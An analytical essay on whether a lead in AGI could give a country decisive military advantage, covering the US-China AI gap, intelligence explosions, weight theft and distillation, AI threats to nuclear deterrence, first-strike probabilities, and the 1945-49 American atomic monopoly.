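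UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, puts the gap in cyber skills at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. The seven-month figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks, including "The Last Ones", where GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model from November 2025. UK AISI regards the network result as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. UK AISI did not try to get the most out of the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

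The gap may have stopped narrowing. UK AISI warned that open models might not repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. By October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber gap at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model. Epoch and UK AISI used different tests, so Epoch's higher figure does not prove that the gap had widened again.

These estimates all measure how long ago the frontier was where the follower is now, which may differ from how long the follower will need to reach today's frontier. A follower with fewer chips may need longer. Companies also release models in jumps, so comparing a laggard with the nearest model above or below it will overstate or understate the gap. The blogger scaling01, who makes this point in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers to compare smooth lines fitted to many models. The estimates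 also leave out models that companies have built but not released. Cotra thinks a company in the lead might keep its most advanced AI to itself, in which case the true gap could be much larger than the public one.

Taken at face value, though, today's leads are short. A seven-month lead would be worth about six years of military progress at ten times the usual speed, and about one year at 1.8 times. For it to be worth 25 years, AI would have to make military progress more than forty times as fast. Aschenbrenner's six-month safety pause would leave one month of the lead.

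### What could widen a lead?

Cotra argues that in an intelligence explosion, a company a few months ahead when AI begins to match human AI researchers could soon have systems vastly more powerful than its competitors'. If AI capability, by some measure, doubles every year, a developer with a six-month lead has systems about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. If it doubles every month, the same lead is six doublings, which makes the leader's systems 64 times as capable. The rival would still reach the leader's current level six months later if nothing stopped it, so the leader would have to use its advantage quickly.

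Rendall and colleagues draw on Forethought's work to describe several feedback loops that could drive such an explosion. AI could improve AI software, the quality of chips, or the ability to make chips in large numbers. The software loop could run fastest, because a better algorithm can be used immediately in existing data centres, while a better chip has to be manufactured first. This loop would favour the country that already had the best models and the most chips. Making more chips requires new factories, machines and power stations, so that loop would favour whichever country could build them fastest.

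Hardware limits even the software loop, because AI researchers test ideas by running experiments on expensive chips. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), experiments take up most of the computing budget at AI companies. A million automated researchers with no more chips than before would produce many more ideas than they could test. They might choose their experiments better or learn more from small ones, and much of the disagreement about an intelligence explosion is over how much that would help.

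**Is AI research already speeding itself up?** Rendall and colleagues suggest that the early stages of the loop are arguably visible, because coding agents now do so much AI engineering. Public measurements do not yet show an explosion. Epoch AI finds that frontier models' scores on its index have risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. These models work through a problem at length before they answer. Non-reasoning models have improved by only 6 points a year. The clearest recent change of pace therefore came from a new kind of model rather than from AI taking over the research.

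If AI were already making AI research much faster, the line should have started to bend upwards. A straight line does not rule out a smaller speed-up, because each further point may be harder to gain than the last, and AI's help may be what has kept the line straight. The index is also based mostly on released models, so it cannot show recent progress in a company's unreleased systems. In April 2026 Epoch AI's newsletter described the effect on companies' own research as perhaps noticeable "but not game-changing", and expected that to change within a few years. A speed-up large enough to make a lead of a few months decisive had been forecast but not observed.

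A country with more computing power can run more experiments and train larger models. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Some innovations, including the transformer design behind today's language models, help more at larger scale, so the companies with the most chips gain the most from them.

According to Epoch AI's newsletter, the gap between American and Chinese models is unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years. US export controls restrict China's access to the best chips, and China's own chipmakers can't yet match them. Zhipu's chief executive, Tang Jie, has said that the gap may be widening. Aschenbrenner was less confident of the American advantage in 2024. He estimated that a Huawei chip's performance per dollar was only two to three times worse than that of Nvidia's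 equivalent. He also thought electricity would limit the largest projects more than chips would, and China adds generating capacity quickly. China can also smuggle chips or rent them abroad through cloud services.

**Economic growth.** A country with AGI might outgrow its rivals and then outspend them. Suppose its economy grows by 30 per cent a year while everyone else's grows by 3 per cent. If it starts with a quarter of world output, roughly the American share today, it would produce more than the rest of the world combined in under five years. Aschenbrenner thinks growth of tens of per cent a year is plausible, and expects the leader's economy to "trounce" those behind within a decade at most.

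The others would have to keep growing slowly for all that time. If they got the same technology a year later and also began to grow by 30 per cent, the leader would have gained about 26 per cent on them and would gain no more, because economies growing at the same constant rate stay in the same proportion. To pull further ahead of rivals with the same technology, the leader would need growth that speeds up as its economy gets larger. If its output doubled in a year, then in six months, then in three, it would be eight times its original size after 21 months. A rival one year behind on the same path would not yet have doubled.

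No economy has grown like that, and mines, power stations and factories would have to keep pace. Faster growth could also end at some physical limit, and the rival would then catch up. Outgrowing everyone can therefore extend a lead that already lasts for years, or one that the leader protects by holding its rivals back. The leader would also have to outgrow its rivals' combined strength. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that, unless AI gives the winner a decisive advantage, the other countries can at least resist the winner together and may eventually catch up.

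### What could close it?

Theft could wipe out a lead in a day. A model's trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would fit on a portable drive. The thief wouldn't need the data, the failed experiments or the years of research that went into the model. Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that security at American AI companies was so poor that China could easily infiltrate them. He thought the worst case would be the theft of an automated AI researcher just as it became able to start an intelligence explosion. China could then start its own, and if it took fewer precautions it might reach superintelligence first. He also feared that North Korea or Iran might steal the weights of a superintelligence and use it to invent weapons.

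A country that stole a model would have only the version that existed at the time of the theft. To keep up, it would have to steal again or improve the model on its own, and it would need chips to run the model in either case. With a tenth of the leader's chips, it could run about a tenth as many copies, so a large advantage in computing power would preserve part of the lead. Theft would therefore be most damaging between countries with similar amounts of hardware.

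Algorithms may be harder to protect than weights, because an employee can carry an idea out in his head. Aschenbrenner estimated that better algorithms could soon be worth as much to the United States as a computing cluster ten or even a hundred times larger, and he expected China to steal the most important ones unless the companies improved their security. Soviet spies obtained secrets of the American atomic bomb in a similar way. Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage from AI short-lived.

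Better security also slows the leader's researchers if it stops them from talking freely or working on ordinary computers. Military use creates more places to steal the weights from, at least when they have to run on ships, at bases or in drones that might lose their connection to a data centre. An AGI that never leaves one guarded building is safer from thieves, but the armed forces can do less with it. Some people conclude that only a state could protect the weights well enough.

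A rival can learn from a model without stealing it, by asking it many questions and training its own model on the answers. This is called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing it to Claude. Epoch AI's newsletter estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens this way. Researchers used only about 4 billion tokens to transfer much of the skill of DeepSeek's R1 model to smaller models. The best of these scored 72.6 per cent on a hard mathematics test and the smallest scored 28.9, compared with 79.8 for R1.

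The newsletter concludes that distillation might let a company reach nearly the same broad abilities with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less. Distillation works better for narrow skills than for general ability. The newsletter Interconnects argues that it contributed relatively little to Kimi K3, and credits Moonshot's skill at scaling up known methods instead. If that is right, an American company could block every suspicious account and still face a strong Chinese competitor.

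The leader can stop distillation by refusing to let outsiders use the model. A state that kept its AGI for military work would do this anyway, although the company that built it would lose its customers. Restricting access would not protect the lead from spies.

**Published research and rediscovery.** Rivals can also rebuild an invention from public clues. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. Once one laboratory shows that something works, others know it is worth trying.

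Copying an idea still takes time. Epoch AI's newsletter describes a hypothetical rival that learns exactly how a new model works on the day it comes out. If the rival then needs three months for a training run, the leader has three more months to move ahead. American companies can also learn from Chinese papers and open-weight models.

Researchers who change jobs take what they know with them, but this probably helps the United States more than China for now. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. If the United States drove them out, through visa rules or suspicion, it would be helping China.

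A government that realised it was losing could put far more money, electricity and people into AI. Aschenbrenner compares China to Google, which seemed far behind when ChatGPT came out in late 2022 but was a serious competitor a year and a half later. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues wrote that China did not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence, but Epoch AI's newsletter had reported signs in the latest Five-Year Plan that China might be moving towards a larger effort.

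Google already had the chips, engineers and data centres, so it mainly had to redirect them. China would have to make or obtain many more chips, and new chip factories take years to build. Mobilisation could therefore do little to close a six-month lead. Theft is the greater threat to a lead that short. But mobilisation could be very effective against the lead of two or three years that Aschenbrenner's comparison with the Gulf War requires.

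## Could AGI defeat nuclear deterrence?

Even a long lead in AGI might not help a country against a rival that could still destroy its cities. Nuclear powers protect themselves with a second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces that can survive an attack and retaliate. A country that attacks such a power should expect terrible losses at home, however good its drones or hackers are. To gain a decisive advantage, the country with AGI would have to remove its rival's ability to retaliate, or reduce the likely damage to a level it was willing to accept.

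James Fearon argues in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues that AGI would not end nuclear deterrence. He starts from the strategist Thomas Schelling's point that nuclear weapons were revolutionary because a state could use them on an enemy's population without first defeating its army. North Korea has 2 per cent of China's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it extremely dangerous to invade. Before nuclear weapons, a country that weak would have needed a powerful ally. AGI could make strong countries much richer and better armed without removing that danger.

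Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which depends on strength. He compares a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger opponent. But nuclear deterrence protects only what a country might plausibly fight a nuclear war over. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, point out that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine. They argue that if China won the race to AGI and deterrence held, the United States could no longer police the South China Sea but could still defend its own territory.

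Goldstein and Salib therefore think that whether AGI breaks deterrence matters more than who builds AGI first. They report that Aschenbrenner thinks it would, because superintelligence would use better sensors to locate an enemy's nuclear weapons and billions of tiny drones to disable them. They think he could be right but find it far from obvious.

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, reaches nearly the same conclusion as Aschenbrenner without assuming superintelligence. He argues that a disarming strike has always been physically possible but far too expensive. By the mid-2030s, he thinks, AI could cut the cost of military hardware to about a tenth, and a country with a large lead in AI could then afford such a strike. That country would have to destroy most of the enemy's nuclear weapons, delay or block the order to launch the rest, and shoot down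 any missiles that were still launched.

### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Submarines are the hardest targets because they are so difficult to detect, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, explained on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly have to listen for submarines, and modern ones are very quiet compared with the sea. They are so hard to hear that they sometimes collide with one another.

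AI might find submarines by combining clues too faint to use separately. A steel hull slightly disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, and a moving submarine can leave a wake that satellite radar might pick up. Pimpale suggests adding satellites that scan the water with lasers, which he says could detect submarines down to about 200 metres in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow each submarine, because the satellites would see it only now and then.

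All of this would need a huge amount of equipment in the sea. Today's underwater drones have limited endurance and can't communicate covertly over long distances. Some sensors would also have to go into waters where the defender could remove or sabotage them. Russian and Chinese submarines generally stay near home, where their own navies can protect them. A defender could also create decoys by playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point suggests a more advanced version, a fleet of drones that behave like missile submarines and change their signatures as they go.

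The attacker would have to destroy every submarine, because a single one may carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy. Even if the attacker knew roughly where a submarine was, it might have to use many nuclear weapons on a large area of ocean to be sure of sinking it. The forum post *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* notes that this would be a particular problem for China, which has only about 600 warheads.

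Submarines have been easier to find in the past. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy became good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The Soviet Union was slow to respond. Winter-Levy says the American advantage was never enough for a completely disarming strike. But *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a longer version of Pimpale's argument, reports that many Americans in the 1980s believed their country was close to being able to carry one out.

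Specialists disagree about whether submarines will remain hard to detect. *Transparent Oceans?* (2020), which looked ahead to the 2050s, warned that the task of countering new detection methods "may be insuperable". Stefanick (2025) argues that navies can use the same new sensors to protect their own submarines, that protection will very likely improve faster than the threat, and that submarines will probably remain reliable for at least 20 years. His forecast leaves open what would happen if AI squeezed several decades of research into those 20 years.

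Mobile launchers, the large lorries that carry some Russian and Chinese missiles, may be more vulnerable to AI. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. An AI that searched them properly could greatly reduce the area where a launcher might be, and therefore the number of warheads needed to destroy it.

The defender has cheap countermeasures. It can hide launchers in tunnels or under netting, move them faster between hiding places, and build dummies. In a crisis it could attack the satellites. None of this requires AGI, as Winter-Levy emphasises, so a country that had lost the AI race could still do it.

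But launchers benefit only if they leave their bases. Pimpale says Russia and China keep most of theirs in garrisons in peacetime. He therefore thinks a surprise attack in peacetime has the best chance of success, since the attacker would know where everything was except a few submarines at sea. A worried government could keep more launchers on the road and more submarines on patrol, but this would cost more and increase the risk of accidents.

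### Stopping the order to launch

A missile is useless if nobody can order its crew to fire, so an attacker might target the sensors that warn of an attack, the leaders who decide how to respond, or the networks that carry their orders. Winter-Levy thinks cyberattacks are the most plausible way for AI to weaken these systems, and also the hardest to assess from outside.

Nuclear command-and-control systems have a lot of redundancy. The American one has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars and airborne command posts. Some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground. Networks use different software and radio frequencies, and some parts use hardly any digital technology. Goldstein and Salib observe that the weapons themselves aren't networked and could work with 1950s technology.

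Cutting leaders off from their nuclear forces may not prevent retaliation. Britain's nuclear-armed submarines each carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions for what the commander should do if an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to ensure retaliation even if an attack killed its leaders, and Russia has reportedly kept it.

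Fearon adds that most of the damage from a cyberattack would be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons before the defender repaired its networks. Winter-Levy therefore sees hacking as a way to gain time, and a short delay could be very useful. Missiles take about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China, but missiles from a submarine near the coast might arrive in ten. Pimpale estimates that leaders need at least 15 minutes to assess a warning and give an order.

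The defender can respond with launch on warning, a policy of firing its missiles before the incoming ones land. If it works, the attacker hits empty silos. But the defender's leaders have to act on sensor data that can be wrong. An attacker that interfered with early warning might delay retaliation, or might trigger the launch it was trying to prevent.

### Shooting down the missiles that remain

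An attacker with good missile defences would not need a perfect first strike. This is why the United States and the Soviet Union limited such defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the treaty as evidence that the superpowers had to maintain mutual deterrence deliberately.

Today's missile defences are far too small to stop a large Russian attack. Pimpale writes that the United States has 44 interceptors, each with a 55 per cent chance of hitting its target. If it fired four at each of 11 missiles, and every shot was independent, it would have about a 63 per cent chance of stopping all 11. It would then have no interceptors left for the hundreds of missiles that Russia could still launch.

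Pimpale imagines about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. So many are needed partly because satellites in low orbit keep moving, and only a few would be near the launch sites at the right moment. He expects AI to make this affordable and measures the change by the cost-exchange ratio, the amount one side must spend to cancel out each dollar the other spends. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, so the defence loses. If AI cut the interceptor's cost to $100,000, the defence would win easily.

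That example depends on costs falling a hundredfold, but his main forecast is a tenfold fall. At a tenth of its price, the interceptor would cost the same as the missile. The enemy could then add decoys, which are usually much cheaper than interceptors.

Even the tenfold figure is uncertain. Pimpale supports it with the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and administration, which he thinks AI could largely take over, make up roughly half to two-thirds of their spending. If both became free and nothing else changed, total costs would fall only two- or threefold. To reach tenfold, AI would also have to remove between two-thirds and four-fifths of the cost of making and launching the rockets. Pimpale expects large savings there too. One example he gives is the star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing and can cost over $100,000,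 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. But an army buying 100,000 interceptors would already spread its research costs over many units, so AI would save it less on research per interceptor.

The defender could also get around missile defences. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to travel thousands of miles underwater, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defence. Fearon even suggests that a desperate state could smuggle small nuclear weapons into its enemy's territory in advance. An AGI might detect some of these threats, but to make its owner safe it would have to stop nearly all of them, including ones nobody had tried before.

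### How certain would an attacker have to be?

Suppose that a country has 100 missile launchers and that an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that no launcher survives is

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

or about 37 per cent. There is another 37 per cent chance that exactly one survives, and a 26 per cent chance that two or more do. An attack that nearly always works against a single launcher will therefore usually fail to disarm the country.

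| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance that none of 100 survives | Chance that none of 200 survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | almost 0 |
| 99% | 37% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 82% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 98% |

If an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, the defender can cut the chance of losing them all from 37 to 13 per cent by doubling their number. If the attacker has a 99.9 per cent chance against each one, doubling helps much less. Missile defence can help the attacker as much as better aim. With the original number of launchers, a 99 per cent chance of destroying each, one missile per launcher, and interceptors that stop nine in ten of the surviving missiles, the chance that nothing gets through rises from 37 to 90 per cent. This is why Pimpale thinks missile defence makes the plan workable.

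The figures in the table hold only if the launchers survive or fail independently. In the extreme case of a shared failure, an attack disables either every launcher or none, depending on whether the attacker exploits one hidden flaw in the launch system. If the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of exploiting it, each launcher still has a 99 per cent chance of failing, but they all fail together, so the attack disarms the country 99 per cent of the time. An AGI that found such a flaw would not need to track down a hundred lorries. Defenders guard against this by keeping several kinds of weapon and several ways to send orders.

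A single failure could also affect the attacker's whole strike. A mistake in how the AI tells real launchers from dummies, for example, could affect every target. In the extreme case, the remaining 1 per cent is the chance that all 100 launchers survive. The attacker would then face nearly full retaliation when it had expected one or two missiles at most.

It would also have to know that the 99 per cent figure was right. To be 95 per cent confident that a system fails less than 1 per cent of the time, engineers need about 300 tests in a row without failure. They could test a missile or a sensor that often, at great expense, but nobody can rehearse the entire attack on an enemy's real forces even once, because the rehearsal would look like the start of a war. Fearon thinks that even an AGI could not reliably estimate the chance of success for an operation with thousands of uncertain steps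 and no real tests. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official who took part in the 80,000 Hours interview, asks whether a president would believe an AI that claimed to know where every Chinese nuclear weapon was.

Better simulations would help only so far, because they would have to include decoys and procedures that the defender had worked hard to conceal. Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues that combining all the sensor data may be computationally intractable even for a very advanced AI. Winter-Levy doesn't go quite that far. Geist also expects AI to help people deceive each other, and Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* quotes his phrase for this, a "fog of war machine".

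A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows how much the attacker's confidence matters. Let *π* be the chance that a first strike succeeds, *D* the damage if it fails and *I* the cost of carrying it out. Striking is better than waiting only if the value of winning is greater than

(*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*

If *I* is small, the prize must be worth 1.7 times the damage from retaliation when the chance of success is 37 per cent, but only about a ninth of the damage at 90 per cent and about a hundredth at 99 per cent. The paper predicts that AGI will differ from nuclear weapons because its model assumes that the winner dominates everyone else completely and no second strike is possible. Fearon disputes that assumption.

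The formula treats every failure as equally bad, which not all strategists accept. On the classic view of mutually assured destruction, destroying 90 per cent of Russia's arsenal would be almost pointless, because the remaining 10 per cent could still devastate the United States. Supporters of "damage limitation", which has long been American policy, think losing 20 cities is much worse than losing two. For a leader who would accept one surviving launcher, the odds of success in the first example rise from 37 to 74 per cent. AGI could therefore make a strike more tempting to a government willing to lose some cities, even if it could never guarantee destroying every launcher.

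Leaders may hold back for other reasons. When only the United States had nuclear weapons, it did not attack the Soviet Union. Pimpale argues that more accurate missiles with smaller warheads could reduce deaths in the target country from millions to tens of thousands, which might weaken the taboo against using nuclear weapons. But retaliation against the attacker's own cities would still be just as terrible.

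### Who would adapt faster?

Each of these countermeasures takes time. Winter-Levy compares how quickly the leader turns better AI into a threat with how quickly its rivals protect their forces. If the leader is faster, its rivals are vulnerable for a time.

In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster than before. By 2040 the science would have made as much progress as it would once have made in a century. The US Navy is replacing its missile submarines with 12 of the new Columbia class. Before the last of them was first deployed, the science of finding submarines would be 50 years beyond the level otherwise expected when the class retires.

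The Navy could not redesign its submarines that quickly. According to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), construction of the first Columbia-class submarine formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the class should serve until late in the century. Even modest changes to nuclear warheads usually take ten years.

The tenfold speed-up is an assumption, and Pruet and colleagues stress that nobody can yet measure how much AI will accelerate science. As an example of how it might, they mention that researchers are using generative AI to look for superconductors that work at higher temperatures. These could lead to better magnetic sensors for finding submarines, but there are no confirmed breakthroughs. Even after a century's worth of laboratory progress, the sensors would still have to be built and placed in the ocean. The Navy could also change where its submarines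 patrol, or surround them with decoys, long before it replaced the submarines themselves.

Pimpale thinks the attacker would usually move faster, because its better AI would help it respond to each countermeasure. He estimates that an attacker with a sufficient lead would need two to five years to become able to disarm a rival. Today's gap between American and Chinese models is about seven months. A rival that got similar AI seven months later could soon make its own missiles, decoys and launchers more cheaply, but Pimpale's cost comparison assumes the rival's costs stay the same. His argument is therefore much stronger for Russia, which has no major AI industry, than for China.

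How quickly rivals adapt also depends on what they can see. A hundred thousand interceptors or an ocean full of sensors would be hard to hide, although Pimpale suggests disguising weapons in orbit as space data centres. A better program for analysing existing satellite pictures could remain secret, and Winter-Levy warns that a country's mobile launchers might then become vulnerable without the country noticing. But such a program would expose only part of the arsenal, because it would not find submarines. More complete methods would give rivals more time to respond, since interceptors, for example, would take years to build.

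Fearon's case that deterrence would hold is therefore strong if the lead in AI is short. It is weaker if the lead lasts many years, or if an intelligence explosion quickly produces new kinds of sensor and the factories to make them. He admits that time lags could matter and that AGI might improve the odds that a first strike would succeed until the defender responded. Lalwani and Winter-Levy also think deterrence will probably hold, but Lalwani says a very fast takeoff "could really change the calculus".

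### The danger of belief alone

A government that fears losing its nuclear deterrent may act long before any rival can take it away. According to SIPRI (2026), a peace research institute in Stockholm, Chinese experts already worry that AI could weaken nuclear deterrence. Goldstein and Salib expect threatened states to take dangerous precautions. These states might let more people authorise a launch, in case an attack killed the president, or build machines that retaliate automatically.

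Two American analysts, Lowther and McGiffin, suggested in 2019 that the United States might need an AI-based system to respond automatically to a nuclear attack, as *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) recounts. North Korea announced in 2022 that it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an enemy attack endangered its command system. Automatic retaliation may make deterrence more credible, but it also leaves less time to discover a mistake.

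The Soviet Union used a computer program called VRYAN to assess the risk of an American first strike. *Out of the Loop Again* links the program to the scare of November 1983, when the Soviets put nuclear forces on higher readiness during a NATO exercise called Able Archer. The United States was not about to attack, but a government that expected an attack could easily misread what it saw. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the more states fear a disarming strike, the more seriously they will have to take ambiguous signs of one.

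The formula for a first strike shows why this fear is so dangerous. It assumes that waiting is safe. If a government expects to lose *W* by waiting, because its rival will soon be able to disarm and coerce it, then the prize it needs before it strikes falls to

(*I* + (1 − *π*)*D* − *W*) / *π*

If *W* is large enough, the result is negative, and the government would prefer to strike even if it gained nothing else by winning. It might instead attack its rival's AI projects while it still could.

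Fearon thinks a deliberate first strike of this kind is unlikely, since it would be as complex and untestable as any other. He is more worried about a crisis in which each side fears the other is about to strike. The Modern War Institute essay points out that uncertainty could sometimes help, because a government that doubts its information may hesitate to attack. But under a policy of launch on warning, a government that hesitates risks losing its missiles.

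Pimpale expects states to shorten their decision times and rely more on launch on warning even before anyone has built the new weapons. Suppose a country has one serious false alarm a year, and each alarm carries a 0.1 per cent chance that its leaders will launch. Over 50 years, the chance of an accidental nuclear war is about 5 per cent. If fear and haste raise the yearly chance to 1 per cent, the 50-year chance is nearly 40 per cent.

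## What did the American atomic monopoly achieve?

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945, when it tested the first atomic bomb, until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested one. During those four years, the Soviet Union installed communist governments across Eastern Europe, blockaded West Berlin and built its own bomb, which suggests that a technical monopoly does not easily turn into political control.

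### A small and clumsy arsenal

The United States had very few bombs at first. The US Department of Energy (1993) released official totals decades later. *Table of US Nuclear Warheads, 1945-2002*, from the American environmental group NRDC, gives higher totals.

| Year | Department of Energy | NRDC |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |

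Early in 1947 the United States probably had enough parts in storage to make seven bombs, but none was fully assembled. Hardly anyone knew this. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) recounts that Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that put the bomb under civilian control, complained in 1949 that only a few officials could say whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred.

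Even military planners had to guess how many atomic bombs they would have. *Atomic Cowboys* (Battle, 2026) describes Broiler, a 1947 war plan to drop 34 atomic bombs on 24 Soviet cities, including seven on Moscow. The planners assumed that they would have at least 100 bombs. In June 1948 the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that made and guarded the weapons, had barely 50.

The air force would also have struggled to deliver them. In 1947 it had 22 B-29 bombers able to carry an atomic bomb, and some targets were too far away for the crews to fly home. The history site Weapons and Warfare says the bombers would have needed five or six days to prepare, collect their bombs from the Commission and reach a forward base. The crews also did not know exactly where to go. According to Battle, the United States had no agents inside the Soviet Union before 1949 and relied heavily on interviews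 with former soldiers who had fought there. The head of the US Navy said openly that the air force did not know accurately where its targets were.

Meanwhile, the Soviet army could have invaded Western Europe. By 1948 the Soviet Union had 175 divisions and its Eastern European allies had 75, against fewer than 20 American and European divisions. Many of the Soviet divisions were well below full strength, but American planners still expected to lose much of Western Europe at the start of a war. In 1948 they hoped, at best, for a fighting retreat to the Rhine.

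The bombs might not have won such a war. The Harmon Report, a 1949 study for the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, examined an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. It concluded that the attack would destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry but would not break the public's will, and might even strengthen it (Gentile 2000, *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*). By the standard used here, the American monopoly was not a decisive military advantage, because the United States could not count on defeating the Soviet Union with losses it would accept.

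### Bargaining in 1945 and 1946

American leaders tried to use the bomb as diplomatic leverage. At a meeting of foreign ministers in London in September 1945, Secretary of State James Byrnes reportedly told his Soviet counterpart, Vyacheslav Molotov, that he would "pull an atomic bomb out of" his hip pocket if Molotov didn't stop stalling. The meeting ended without agreement. In December Byrnes went to Moscow and agreed to recognise the Soviet-backed governments of Romania and Bulgaria once they had added a few ministers from other parties.

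The American atomic monopoly was not much of a threat to the Soviet Union. The United States had a handful of bombs and did not want to fight a country that had been its ally until the summer of 1945. The Soviet Union also had troops in Eastern Europe and cared more about the region than the United States did.

The Soviet withdrawal from Iran in 1946 looks more like a success, but Stalin had other reasons to withdraw. Soviet troops stayed in northern Iran past their March deadline, then left that spring. By then Iran had taken its case to the United Nations and promised Stalin an oil concession. President Harry Truman later claimed that he had sent Stalin an ultimatum, but historians have found no record of one.

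The American government's boldest proposal was to give up the monopoly in return for a guarantee that nobody else would build a bomb. The government's Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946 argued that inspection alone would fail, because it would take a huge number of inspectors and good scientists would refuse to do work so much like policing. The report proposed instead that an international authority run all the dangerous parts of atomic energy.

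The financier Bernard Baruch presented a stricter version to the United Nations that June. He added punishments for violators, which no great power could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the new system was working. Five days later the Soviet Union proposed that countries first ban and destroy all atomic weapons and then discuss how to enforce the ban.

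Each side asked the other to take the risk first. The Baruch Plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory and hand over its atomic programme while the Americans still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have given up its main counterweight to the Soviet army in exchange for a promise. American forces tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll in July, during the talks. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in practice ended the plan's chances. Stalin already had a bomb programme and could expect the monopoly to end, so he had little reason to accept a permanent ban on Soviet bombs.

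### Berlin

In June 1948 the Soviet Union cut the roads, railways and canals to the western sectors of Berlin, which lay deep inside the Soviet zone of Germany. The American military governor, General Lucius Clay, wanted to send an armed convoy through, but Truman judged an airlift less risky. The UK Government's *Coal, Calories and Candy Bombers* (2018) describes the airlift as entirely improvised and credits it with saving two and a half million people from starvation.

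On 16 July the American and British air forces announced that B-29s would come to Britain, according to the amateur history site Project 1947. A B-29 had bombed Hiroshima, so the move clearly implied a nuclear threat, but the bombers sent that summer could not carry atomic weapons. Truman also resisted his defence secretary's pressure to transfer the bombs from the Atomic Energy Commission to the military.

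The Soviet Union lifted the blockade in May 1949 without driving the Western powers out of Berlin. Officials in Washington came to believe that the bombers had helped. Stalin's forces harassed the transport planes but did not shoot them down, and the monopoly may well have made him more careful. But he would have had reason to avoid a war with the United States even without the bomb, and he may have expected the airlift to fail during the winter. The monopoly did not stop him from starting the blockade, and he kept it up for almost 11 months. At most, the bomb helped the United States keep a position it already held.

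### Why not attack first?

A country about to lose a monopoly is tempted to use it while it lasts. Gentile found that this idea was common among American officers in the late 1940s, although they were often cryptic about it. After the Bikini tests, a board of scientists and officers concluded that the country must be ready to strike before an enemy could do significant damage. The Joint Chiefs sent the report to the White House and bracketed the passages on striking first so that the president would consider them carefully.

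Preventive war never became policy. Gentile attributes this partly to the American ideal of not striking first and partly to uncertainty about what would justify an attack. Hostile speeches hardly seemed enough, and it was not obvious that a Soviet bomb would be either. Truman wrote in his memoirs, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." Gentile warns that Truman was projecting a later idea of deterrence onto these years, when the war plans were about winning.

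The most public calls for preventive war came in 1950, after the monopoly had ended. In August Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said the United States should be willing to pay "even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, recommended preventive war in an interview soon afterwards, and the head of the air force removed him from his post. Time's *Background For War* (1950) summarised the case for attacking, which was that America's effective superiority in atomic weapons would never again be so great, and that the Soviet Union might soon have a couple of hundred bombs, enough to wreck American industry.

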